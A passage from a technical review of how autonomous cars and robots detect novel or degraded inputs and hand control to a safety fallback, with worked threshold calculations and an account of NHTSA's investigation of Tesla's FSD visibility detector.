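| Fully retrained | 133 | 593 | 726 |

The correction reduced the total number of failures by 43%, counting the new ones. In the scenarios that the original policy drove safely, the gate opened in 5.8% of cases and for 1.2% of the time, and the average comfort score changed by less than half a point out of 100. Interventions were not rare in the 244 unsafe scenarios, where the gate was open 39% of the time. It never opened in about 42 of these scenarios, and in about 85 others it opened but the car still failed.

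Guan and Li prove that the method keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. They assume that both sets of states are known exactly, but the gate uses networks that only estimate them, and the training labels for $F$ come from simulated drives of limited length.

### Why a hard switch may remain

If the car is in neither set, the gate stays closed and the original policy keeps driving, even though it is heading for a failure. Guan and Li's example of a motorway with a slip road includes states from which some policy could keep the car safe but the car cannot return to the original policy's feasible set. A separate safety controller could still act in those states. Even if a collision is certain, full braking reduces the impact speed.

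Uncertainty estimates can also be too low in dangerous situations. If none of the training recordings contains an overturned lorry, all the networks may classify one as open road. Their predictions then match, so $\sigma$ is small and the planner picks a high speed. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly optimistic estimates can lead to catastrophic failures, and note that dropout underestimates uncertainty. Limited computing time also forced them to use 5 networks on the real robots instead of the 50 in simulation.

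Making the policy more cautious does not solve the problem, because a policy with overly pessimistic estimates stays slow even where there is no danger. Kahn and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their real quadrotor did not reach its target speed. A car with the same fault would hold up the traffic behind it.

Some dangers give no warning. If a child steps out from between parked vans 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 m/s would need to brake at 11.3 m/s² to stop in time, which is more than most cars can manage. A car that had already slowed to 12 m/s would need 7.2 m/s², so it could avoid the collision, but only if it braked almost fully and at once. A hard switch can command this braking even when the learned policy has failed to detect the child.

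Aksjonov and Kyrki keep their emergency brake after training in case the network encounters an unfamiliar state. Gibson and colleagues' off-road vehicle has a separate speed limiter that abruptly cuts the throttle at about 13.4 m/s, regardless of the planner's output. If the policy seldom gets near the limit, such a switch rarely disrupts ordinary driving, but engineers then have few real activations for checking whether its threshold is right.

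## Novelty as the trigger for fallback

Most of the monitors described so far compute how close the car is to a collision, which works only if the software has recognised the obstacle. If it mistakes an overturned lorry for open road, the safety margin appears adequate until the impact. A novelty monitor computes a novelty score, which measures how much the current input differs from the training data, so it doesn't need to identify the lorry. The car falls back to the safety controller when the score exceeds the novelty threshold.

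### Novel is different from dangerous

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The car follows a van at a normal distance on a dry motorway | The van brakes hard and the gap is too short |
| Novel | Confetti covers an empty street after a parade | An overturned lorry blocks the lane, its underside facing the car |

Training data contain many braking vans, so the novelty score stays low when the van brakes, and the car also needs a danger monitor. The novelty monitor raises a false alarm at the confetti if the learned policy would have driven on safely. The lorry is the case that justifies the novelty monitor, because a danger monitor may never detect it.

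Novelty also depends on the policy's training, so a snow-covered road is novel to a policy trained in Arizona but not to one trained in Norway. A safe scene can also become dangerous because of how the policy reacts to it. *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2020) shows a road image for which a network correctly steers at 0 degrees, but steers at 26 degrees after changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice.

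### Richter and Roy's robot

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) had a camera-guided robot drive fast in familiar places and cautiously everywhere else.

A cautious robot has to be able to stop within the space its sensors have already measured. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and has measured 2 metres of free floor ahead, it can drive at up to 4 m/s. If it has measured only half a metre as it nears a blind corner, it can drive at up to 2 m/s. A neural network can allow more speed because a camera image contains clues about what lies further away. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), explains that such images are informative well beyond the range at which a robot can measure its surroundings reliably.

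The method works as follows.

1. The robot collects camera images and labels them automatically. A neural network learns from them to predict collisions.
2. A second network, an autoencoder, trains on the same kind of images. It compresses each image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them.
3. While the robot drives, the autoencoder rebuilds each new image, and the monitor computes the reconstruction error.
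4. If the error is below the threshold, the robot relies on the collision network.
5. If the error is above it, the robot disregards the collision network and reverts to a safe prior behaviour. It keeps the new images for later training.

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the two images,

$$
n(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2 ,
$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the camera image, $\hat x_i$ its brightness in the rebuilt image, and $N$ the number of pixels. An autoencoder trained on corridors learns a compression that suits corridors, with their long straight edges, and rebuilds a forest path badly. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel is off by 0.05, the score is 0.0025. If every pixel is off by 0.2, the score is 0.04, sixteen times as high. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, the threshold is the 99th percentile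 of the scores on the training images.

In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. Reverting to the safe behaviour in novel environments reduces this gain only slightly. If the robot reverts to the baseline speed on a tenth of its route, it needs 70% of the baseline's time, compared with 67% if it never reverts. It also loses less time to reverting as it learns from new places. Richter reports that the system can even start with no training, in which case everything is novel and the robot begins with the safe behaviour everywhere.

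A robot in a corridor has no passengers and nobody following closely, so a false alarm only delays it. The setting also made novelty easier to detect. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy noted that their environment was highly structured and unlike real roads.

### What other detectors measure

Reconstruction error measures how hard an image is to rebuild, which is only loosely related to how unfamiliar it is. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder on street images from Mountain View, California, and tested it on images from an indoor track for model cars. The track was so plain that the autoencoder rebuilt it with less error than the training images, so the track images were wrongly classed as familiar. The blank side of a lorry might be misclassified for the same reason. Autoencoders also failed to flag images that Chen and colleagues had brightened to imitate strong sunlight,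 although the steering network's errors grew with the brightness.

A variational autoencoder describes an image with probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, used one with 25 variables per image, each with a mean and a spread. One of the 25 was the steering command, so the same network both steered and measured novelty, and it steered almost as accurately as a network that only steered. To score an image, the monitor draws 20 samples from the distributions, rebuilds an image from each, and averages the following ratio over all pixels:

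$$
\frac{\lvert x_i - \bar x_i \rvert}{\sigma_i} .
$$

Here $\bar x_i$ is the mean brightness of pixel $i$ in the rebuilt images and $\sigma_i$ is its spread. An error of 0.1 counts as 1 where the spread is 0.1, but as 5 where the spread is 0.02. The score therefore gives less weight to details the network always rebuilds vaguely, such as the distant horizon.

Amini and colleagues recorded about four hours of driving around Boston and trained the network on daytime images. With a threshold that 5% of the training images exceeded, the monitor flagged 97% of night-time images and every image from a camera with a white-balance fault. These results are encouraging, but the night test was easy because darkness changes almost every pixel. Amini and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded images, without having it control a car, and they do not report how badly the network steered at night.

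Saliency-based detectors focus on the parts of the image that affect the driving command. Chen and colleagues compute a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to the steering angle, such as those at the edge of the lane. A second network is trained to predict the size of the steering error from this map and ten numbers from inside the steering network, and the predicted error is the novelty score. A strange building beside the road should therefore affect the score less than a missing lane edge.

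This detector did about as well as the autoencoders on images from entirely different datasets, and it also detected the pixel changes and extra brightness that the autoencoders missed. It had an advantage on the pixel changes because its training included images altered by the same technique. The brightness result is stronger evidence because the training did not include brightened images.

An ensemble measures novelty by how much its networks disagree, a method Kahn and colleagues used on small robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) combined an ensemble with dropout in a simulation with pedestrians, and the policy avoided them more cautiously when its observations were novel. This approach suits graded interventions because caution can increase with disagreement. Richter and Roy object that ensembles and dropout may give inaccurate estimates for inputs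 very different from the training data, which are the inputs a novelty monitor is meant to detect.

### Detection and recovery on a walking robot

A detector that works well on recorded images may still be of little use if the robot cannot act on its alarms. In *Fare*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) tested detection and recovery together on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. They built the detector into the learned policy. During training, a penalty keeps the policy's internal summary of each image close to a standard bell curve. The novelty score measures how far the summary of a new image departs from that curve.

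Fare also computes a heat map of the image regions responsible for a high score. If the unfamiliar region is on one side, the robot turns towards the other. Otherwise, it backs up by reversing its most recent movements. After several failed attempts, it stops and calls for help.

Wang and colleagues ran ten trials for each kind of failure, using a policy trained on 30 hours of human-operated driving. For comparison, they repeated the trials with a version that did not use the heat map and chose its recovery moves at random.

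| Failure | Detected | Handled | Handled with random moves | Average time from detection to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images turn black | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 s |
| Dead end | 100% | 100% | 70% | 8.5 s |
| Blocked path with a way out nearby | 100% | 80% | 70% | 6.7 s |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 90% | 80% | 50% | 2.0 s |

The robot handled the black images and the dead end by calling for help. It also completed a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park without human intervention, although it got stuck in clutter and in a corner and once headed for a railing.

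In a separate comparison on 180 recorded runs, detectors based on reconstruction error did poorly. Wang and colleagues greatly improved one of them by scoring the same trained autoencoder's internal summary instead of the rebuilt pixels. So the older detectors' weakness may come more from comparing pixels than from using autoencoders.

With only ten trials, nine detections are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 55% and over 99%. Every trial on the moving robot contained a failure, so the trials do not give a false-alarm rate. In one recorded example, ordinary chairs and tables set off the detector too early. A two-second recovery time is also less impressive for a car, which travels 30 metres in that time at 15 m/s and cannot back up along a busy lane.

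### Whether the argument for the trigger holds

The argument for using novelty as the trigger has three premises: the learned policy is unreliable on novel inputs, the detector recognises these inputs, and the safety controller is reliable when they occur. If all three hold, switching to the controller on novel inputs makes the car safer.

Novelty predicts policy failure on average, but not for every input. Chen and colleagues warn that similarity-based detectors can be too pessimistic about new images that the network would still handle well. As training data grow, policies should cope with more unusual-looking scenes, and a larger share of the alarms will be false. A policy can also fail on familiar inputs. A network that has learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs will do so at an ordinary junction, where the novelty score is low.

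The detector recognises some kinds of novelty more reliably than others. Night scenes and broken cameras are easy to detect, but autoencoders have failed to recognise washed-out images and plain surfaces as novel. Chen and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to work for all types of novel input. An image can also look familiar when the physical conditions are novel, as when Gibson and colleagues' off-road vehicle slid through mud that its model had not predicted.

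The weakest premise is that the safety controller is reliable in novel situations. A controller that brakes for anything a laser scanner detects can stop for an overturned lorry without recognising it as one. But if the safety controller and the learned policy both get their list of obstacles from the same camera network, and that network misses the lorry, both will drive into it. Waymo's validation layer, for instance, checks trajectories partly against objects that the learned model outputs.

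Suppose a car encounters 100 novel scenes and the learned policy would fail in four of them. A perfect novelty detector triggers the fallback in all 100, so 96 are false alarms. If three of the four failures come from perception errors that the safety controller shares, the fallback may prevent only one. If the controller has an independent sensor, it could prevent all four, with the same 96 false alarms. The trigger's value therefore depends as much on the safety controller's sensors as on the detector.

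A weaker form of the premise holds even when both controllers use the same perception system. A safety controller that cannot detect the lorry can still reduce speed, which gives the car more time to recognise the obstacle and makes the impact less severe if it never does. This supports slowing down in response to novelty, though not necessarily to a full stop.

### Why a novelty alarm can be so abrupt

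At 15 m/s and 30 camera images per second, the distance to an obstacle that the car is already tracking shrinks by at most half a metre between images. A monitor based on that distance can predict when it will cross the threshold and begin a graded correction beforehand. A novelty score can jump from very low to very high within the same 33 milliseconds, for example when the car leaves a tunnel and drives into low sun. A hard switch would then brake fully even if the road were empty.

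The novelty score does not measure the time or distance to a collision, so designers cannot use it to calculate how hard the car should brake. They have to choose the response separately. The table compares some choices for a car travelling at 15 m/s, ignoring delays. The last two columns assume a stationary object that the car never detects.

| Response to the alarm | Speed if the alarm ends after 1 s | Speed on reaching an object 40 m ahead | Speed on reaching an object 20 m ahead |
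|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking at 8 m/s² | 7 m/s | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Steady braking at 3 m/s² | 12 m/s | Stops in time | 10.2 m/s |
| Slowing at 1 m/s² | 14 m/s | 12.0 m/s | 13.6 m/s |

An immediate full stop is better than braking at 3 m/s² only if something lies less than about 38 metres ahead. In the tunnel example that is unlikely, because the car had a clear view of the road a moment earlier. If the last familiar image showed 50 metres of free road, a steady 2.25 m/s² is enough to stop within it. The novelty score doesn't give a distance, so the car can use the one from that image. It can start slowing gently and, if the view clears, speed up again with very little delay.

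This reasoning fails if the last familiar image was misread, or if someone steps into the road while the cameras are dazzled. It also depends on the car starting to slow at once. If the car continues at 15 m/s for two seconds while waiting for the alarm to pass, only 20 of the 50 metres remain, and it must brake at 5.6 m/s² to stop within them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a car could slow down when its surroundings are highly novel, or revert to more conservative driving once the novelty score passes a set tolerance. They did not test either response on a moving car.

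### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, provides evidence from public roads about a related kind of detector. FSD relies on cameras alone and includes a degradation detection system, which should notice when glare, fog or dust impairs their view. Unlike a novelty detector, which measures how familiar the input is, a degradation detector measures how clear the view is. Even fog that is common in the training data can hide a lorry. Both detectors are meant to warn that the policy's output may be untrustworthy, even when the software has found no obstacle. In FSD the fallback is the human driver, who must supervise the car throughout.

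The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of the system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. An alert one second before a crash is too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

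Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This looks like the problem of shared perception, since the detector meant to detect the poor view depended on the same cameras that could not make out the vehicle. An attentive driver is an independent fallback, but only if the system warns them or they notice the danger themselves.

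The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and the updated detector. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents that may be related.

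These are suspected misses, and NHTSA has not established a defect. We can't calculate a miss rate from the crashes because nobody has published how often the detector warned drivers in time. There may have been more than nine crashes, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the missing numbers, among others, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The agency asked how much time passes between the start of an obscured view, its detection, the alert and the disengagement of FSD, and whether the car brakes or steers as FSD disengages. It also requested the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct and incorrect detections. In addition, it asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

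Some of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between misses and false alarms. It asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected the number of misses. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook a real warning.

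Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on driver alerts and unnecessary braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) explains that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

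The same Digital Trends article reports a crash that shows how unreliable a human fallback can be. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed whether FSD was active or whether poor visibility contributed.

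## How a novelty threshold is set

NHTSA asked Tesla for its visibility detector's thresholds as well as its error counts. The counts are hard to interpret without the thresholds, because the same detector can miss most dangerous scenes or interrupt every trip, depending on its threshold. Engineers set novelty thresholds in several ways, and each must account for the large number of images a car processes.

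### How many alarms a car can afford

A monitor that scores 10 camera frames a second scores 36,000 an hour. If 1% of harmless frames exceed the threshold, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To limit false alarms to one per 100 hours of driving, it can flag only about 1 harmless frame in 3.6 million.

Most alarms are false because danger is rare. Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 95% of dangerous frames but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10 million frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous frames and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

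| Share of harmless frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Distance between them at 15 m/s | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 360 | 150 m | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 1.5 km | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 15 km | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 150 km | 49% |
| 1 in 3.6 million | 0.01 | 5,400 km | 97% |

The last column is too optimistic because it assumes that the detector catches 95% of dangerous frames at every threshold. In practice, the detector catches fewer of them at higher thresholds.

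The table also counts each flagged frame as a separate alarm. Flagged frames tend to come in runs, so 360 of them might amount to 36 one-second interventions, which would still be too many for passengers to tolerate with a hard switch.

### A percentile of scores on familiar data

The simplest method is to compute the novelty score for many familiar images and put the threshold near the top of the range:

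$$
\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon).
$$

Here $F(\theta)$ is the share of familiar images that score at or below $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the share allowed to score above it. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the familiar images' scores.

Richter and Roy set the threshold for their camera-guided robot this way. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021), Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang describe that threshold only as "a high percentile" of the errors on the training images. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) also describes a percentile rule. When Rausch and colleagues reproduced the detector, they used the 99th percentile, as in Chen and colleagues' account.

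The rule guarantees a 1% alarm rate only on the images used to set the threshold. Rausch and colleagues trained an improved autoencoder on seven of the ten handwritten digits, and it flagged 8 of 100 new images of those seven digits, probably because it had learned to rebuild its training images better than new ones. Computing the percentile on familiar kinds of images held out of training avoids this problem.

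A percentile is also calculated without novel images, so they may score below it and be missed. The original type of autoencoder recognised letters as novel but missed 83% of the images of the three digits left out of its training. Changing the sizes of the network's layers reduced the misses to 8%. Another version, which checks whether a classifier gives the original and rebuilt images the same label, missed none but flagged 20% of the familiar digits. Rausch and colleagues accept these false alarms because misses are worse for safety. In a car processing ten frames per second, a 20% rate would mean two flagged frames every second.

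Designers sometimes choose the percentile based on how much work the alarms create. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) describes a detector for unusual driving data from the Mars rover Curiosity, with a threshold at the 99.9th percentile to limit how many cases people had to examine closely. This is reasonable when an engineer reviews each alarm, but a threshold chosen this way does not account for how dangerous the flagged cases are.

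To reach false-alarm rates like 1 in 3.6 million, engineers can fit a curve to the scores and read the threshold off its tail. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors. With their fitted values (shape 15, rate 392), the threshold is 0.056 for $\varepsilon$ = 5%, 0.065 for 1% and about 0.11 for 1 in 3.6 million. But they had only 124,638 training images, too few to check whether the curve still fits that far out. If real scores have a fatter tail, false alarms will be far more common than the formula predicts.

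### A point on the curve of misses against false alarms

If engineers also have recordings of failures, they can try many thresholds and count the misses and false alarms at each. Stocco and Calzana did this for two values of $\varepsilon$ in a driving simulator. They ran 72 drives with three learned steering networks, mostly in rain, snow, fog or darkness that the networks had not been trained on. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

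| Setting, variational autoencoder | Misses | False alarms, familiar conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ = 5% | 23% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 1% | 44% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per three-second window produces 2.4 false alarms an hour, 240 times the target of one per 100 hours. According to Stocco and Calzana, lowering $\varepsilon$ below 1% brings both false alarms and detections close to zero, so the detector becomes useless.

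About 30% of the alarms in altered conditions were real, but the tests contained far more danger than ordinary traffic does. If one window in 3,000 is dangerous, or roughly one every two and a half hours, then in familiar conditions about 1 in 180 of the same detector's alarms would be real at the 5% setting, and about 1 in 12 at the 1% setting.

The curve shows which combinations of errors are available, but not which to choose. It also depends on which failures someone has recorded. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that choosing a threshold requires knowing about the anomalies in advance, at least implicitly, although novelties are by definition unanticipated. For example, a threshold tuned on rain and fog may be wrong for an overturned lorry.

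Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative that has no threshold to tune. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image changes the model's prediction from past frames by more than the same image improves the model's estimate made without past frames. They tested this in video games and simulated robot tasks. The method has no setting for the alarm rate, so if it produced ten false alarms an hour in a car, engineers would have to change the model or add a threshold.

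### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Assigning costs to the two errors picks one point on the curve. The expected cost of a threshold is

$$
\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\, M(\theta) + (1-\pi)\, c_{\text{false}}\, A(\theta),
$$

where $\pi$ is the share of windows that are dangerous, $M(\theta)$ the share of those that the monitor misses, $A(\theta)$ the share of harmless windows that it flags, and the two $c$ terms are the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

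In familiar conditions, Stocco and Calzana's 5% setting catches 21 percentage points more of the dangerous windows than the 1% setting, and flags 4.4 points more of the harmless ones. With one dangerous window in 3,000, it is the better choice if

$$
\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}} > \frac{0.044}{0.211} \times 3000 \approx 630 .
$$

The ratio is surely above 630 if a miss means hitting a pedestrian and a false alarm means a second of mild slowing, but it may not be if a false alarm means full braking in front of a vehicle following closely.

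More generally, the best threshold is the score at which

$$
\frac{f_{\text{danger}}(\theta)}{f_{\text{safe}}(\theta)} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}},
$$

where the two functions give how common a score is among dangerous and harmless windows, and their ratio rises with the score. If $\pi$ is 1 in 3,000 and a miss is 300 times as costly as a false alarm, the monitor should flag a window only if its score is at least ten times as common among dangerous windows. If a miss is 30,000 times as costly, it should flag scores that are up to ten times as common among harmless ones.

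This method makes the trade-off explicit, including how much passengers' comfort counts against other people's safety. Its weakness is that it needs inputs nobody knows, namely how often truly novel dangers occur and what scores they would get. A tenfold error in $\pi$ changes the required ratio tenfold.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming any particular curve. Engineers collect $n$ scores from familiar data that the detector did not train on, sort them, and use the score at position

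$$
k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil
$$

from the bottom as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 scores and $\alpha$ = 1%, $k$ is 990.

The proof requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the $k$th calibration score is at most $1 - k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$.

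For a rate of 1 in 3.6 million, the number of scores $n$ must be at least 3,599,999. With fewer, the threshold's rank $k$ is larger than $n$, so no score has that rank. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score in the set. Recording that many frames takes 100 hours at 10 frames a second, but successive frames are nearly identical and so are not exchangeable with a frame from another day. If a score takes ten seconds to become independent of an earlier one, 3.6 million independent scores require 10,000 hours of driving.

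Robotics researchers avoid this problem by calibrating on whole runs. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) smooth the scores from a two-armed robot over 50 time steps and keep only the highest value from each run. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, but not the time steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs, and bounds the chance that a successful run triggers any false alarm.

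This makes the target much easier to reach in a car. With half-hour trips, one false alarm per 100 hours is one in 200 trips, so $\alpha$ is 0.5% and 199 calibration trips, or about 100 hours of driving, are enough. The threshold is then the highest score in any of the 199 trips, so it depends on which trips happened to be recorded. The 0.5% is an average over all the sets of trips that engineers might have recorded, and about one set in twenty would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

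Published experiments use much looser limits on false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which calibrates a threshold that varies over the course of a robot's task, averages its results over $\alpha$ values of 15%, 20% and 25% per run. At 20%, a car on half-hour trips could have a false alarm every two and a half hours, 40 times as often as the target.

Even whole trips are not exchangeable if the car moves to a new city or autumn turns to winter. Ward and colleagues warn that changed surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors invalidate the guarantee, and recommend recalibrating during long deployments. So the guaranteed rate is least reliable in new places, where novelty alarms are most likely.

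A bound on false alarms also does not limit missed detections. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) states that its conformal guarantee covers only familiar data. A detector that gives every image the same score never exceeds its threshold, so it meets any false-alarm limit but misses every unfamiliar image.

Conformal calibration can limit misses instead. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handling a bottle switches to a fallback controller when the predicted chance of a spill exceeds a threshold. Calibration sets this threshold to limit the probability that the monitor accepts an action that would cause a spill.

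Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate a detector to trigger a fallback when a vision network's position errors exceed a set limit. They adapt the conformal method so that its guarantee covers every check during a run. Calibration requires examples of the conditions that cause large errors, so an aircraft trained on American runways would need some trial runs in Europe before operating there. This is practical for a planned change of location, but trials can't be planned for a hazard that nobody has anticipated.

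### A budget of interventions

Another approach starts from how many interventions people can tolerate. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed it for robots that ask a human supervisor for help. The supervisor specifies a budget $\alpha_h$, the share of time steps at which the robot may request an intervention. The method then computes two thresholds from the states that the robot has visited:

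$$
\delta_h = \text{the } (1-\alpha_h)\text{ quantile of novelty}, \qquad
\beta_h = \text{the } (1-\alpha_h)\text{ quantile of risk}.
$$

Novelty is the disagreement between several learned policies about what to do. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task, with later successes counting for less. The robot calls for help if either exceeds its threshold.

With a budget of 1%, a simulated robot that had to put a ring over a peg switched because of novelty in 1.15% of time steps and because of risk in 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues consider both rates approximately within the budget. Together they total 1.94%, almost twice the budget, because the 1% applies to each criterion separately. Giving each criterion half the budget would keep the total near 1%.

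The number of interventions matters because each switch has a cost of its own. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$
B = C\,(L + I),
$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ the time lost in switching back and forth, and $I$ the length of an intervention. If $L$ is 10 time steps, four interventions of 5 steps each cost 60, while one of 20 steps costs 30. Passengers may have a similar preference for one long cautious stretch over four short ones, since much of the discomfort comes from the switches. ThriftyDAgger therefore returns control only when the risk is below its median, a form of hysteresis.

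A budget is easy to understand, but it limits the number of alarms regardless of how much danger there is. A 1% budget computed from a week of the robot's states puts the top 1% above the threshold even if the whole week was safe, and leaves most of the dangerous states below it if 5% were dangerous. The budget also has to be tiny for a car, since 1% of frames at 10 frames a second is again 360 an hour. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget, for instance by lowering it at night when fewer supervisors are available, but the robot needs no less help at night.

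### A threshold that adapts while driving

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use novelty to move the threshold for danger. Their method, SAGE, has several world models that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. It combines this chance, $\hat c$, with the models' uncertainty, $\hat\sigma$, into a danger score that Hu and colleagues call fear:

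$$
F = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma .
$$

The novelty score, which they call curiosity, is the distance $C$ between the predicted next state and the one that the car then observes. It sets the threshold

$$
\tau = \tau_{\max} - \rho(C)\,(\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min}),
$$

where $\rho$ rescales the novelty score using a running average of its recent values. An expert controller takes over when $F$ exceeds $\tau$. It then keeps control for a short minimum dwell time.

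Suppose $\tau_{\max}$ is 0.8, $\tau_{\min}$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the predicted chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.8, the danger score is 0.5. On a familiar road with $\rho$ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.7 and the learned policy keeps control. On an unfamiliar road with $\rho$ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.44 and the expert takes over. Novelty alone can't trigger a takeover, which should prevent many false alarms at harmless novelties such as confetti. But if the models wrongly predict, with low uncertainty, that an overturned lorry is safe, the danger score can stay below even the lowest threshold.

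The running average also means that large prediction errors become normal after several minutes in fog, so $\rho$ may fall and the threshold rise although the fog is as thick as before. Engineers also still have to choose $\tau_{\max}$ and $\tau_{\min}$, and each choice raises the original problem of where to put a threshold.

Hu and colleagues trained policies on traffic scenes from Waymo recordings, some of which they altered to make other vehicles more dangerous. On 100 altered scenes not used in training, SAGE's policy collided in 13.2% of cases, compared with 43.8% for a standard method and 29.0% for one that also learns from a predicted danger signal. SAGE's policy had a lower average acceleration than the standard method's (1.29 against 1.91 m/s²) and drove only slightly slower.

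These figures apparently describe the trained policy driving alone, so they are evidence that it learned something from the expert's interventions. They don't show that the adaptive threshold was responsible, because SAGE was not compared with a version of itself using a fixed threshold. The expert in these scenes was another learned policy, not a hand-designed safety controller. Hu and colleagues warn that the danger score may be wrong when cameras or other sensors are badly impaired, which would make takeovers late or unnecessary. They do not claim a safety guarantee.

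### Waiting for an alarm to persist

Whatever the threshold, the monitor can ignore brief alarms by requiring the score to stay high for several frames in a row. At 10 frames a second, five frames take about half a second. If frames were independent and 1% of harmless ones exceeded the threshold, the probability of five in a row doing so would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, which is roughly one false alarm every 280,000 hours.

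Real frames are far from independent. If low sun dazzles the camera in one frame, it almost certainly does so in the next. Suppose each flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The average run then lasts ten frames, and the 360 flagged frames in an hour form 36 runs. The share of runs that reach five frames is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the rule still lets through about 24 alarms an hour. It removes only a third of the interventions, whereas multiplying the probabilities as if frames were independent would predict that it removes nearly all of them.

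Persistence rules work well against brief faults such as a corrupted image, but they do little about glare, fog or a strange building that stays in view. Waiting longer removes more alarms, but it may not separate dangerous scenes from harmless ones, because both can last equally long.

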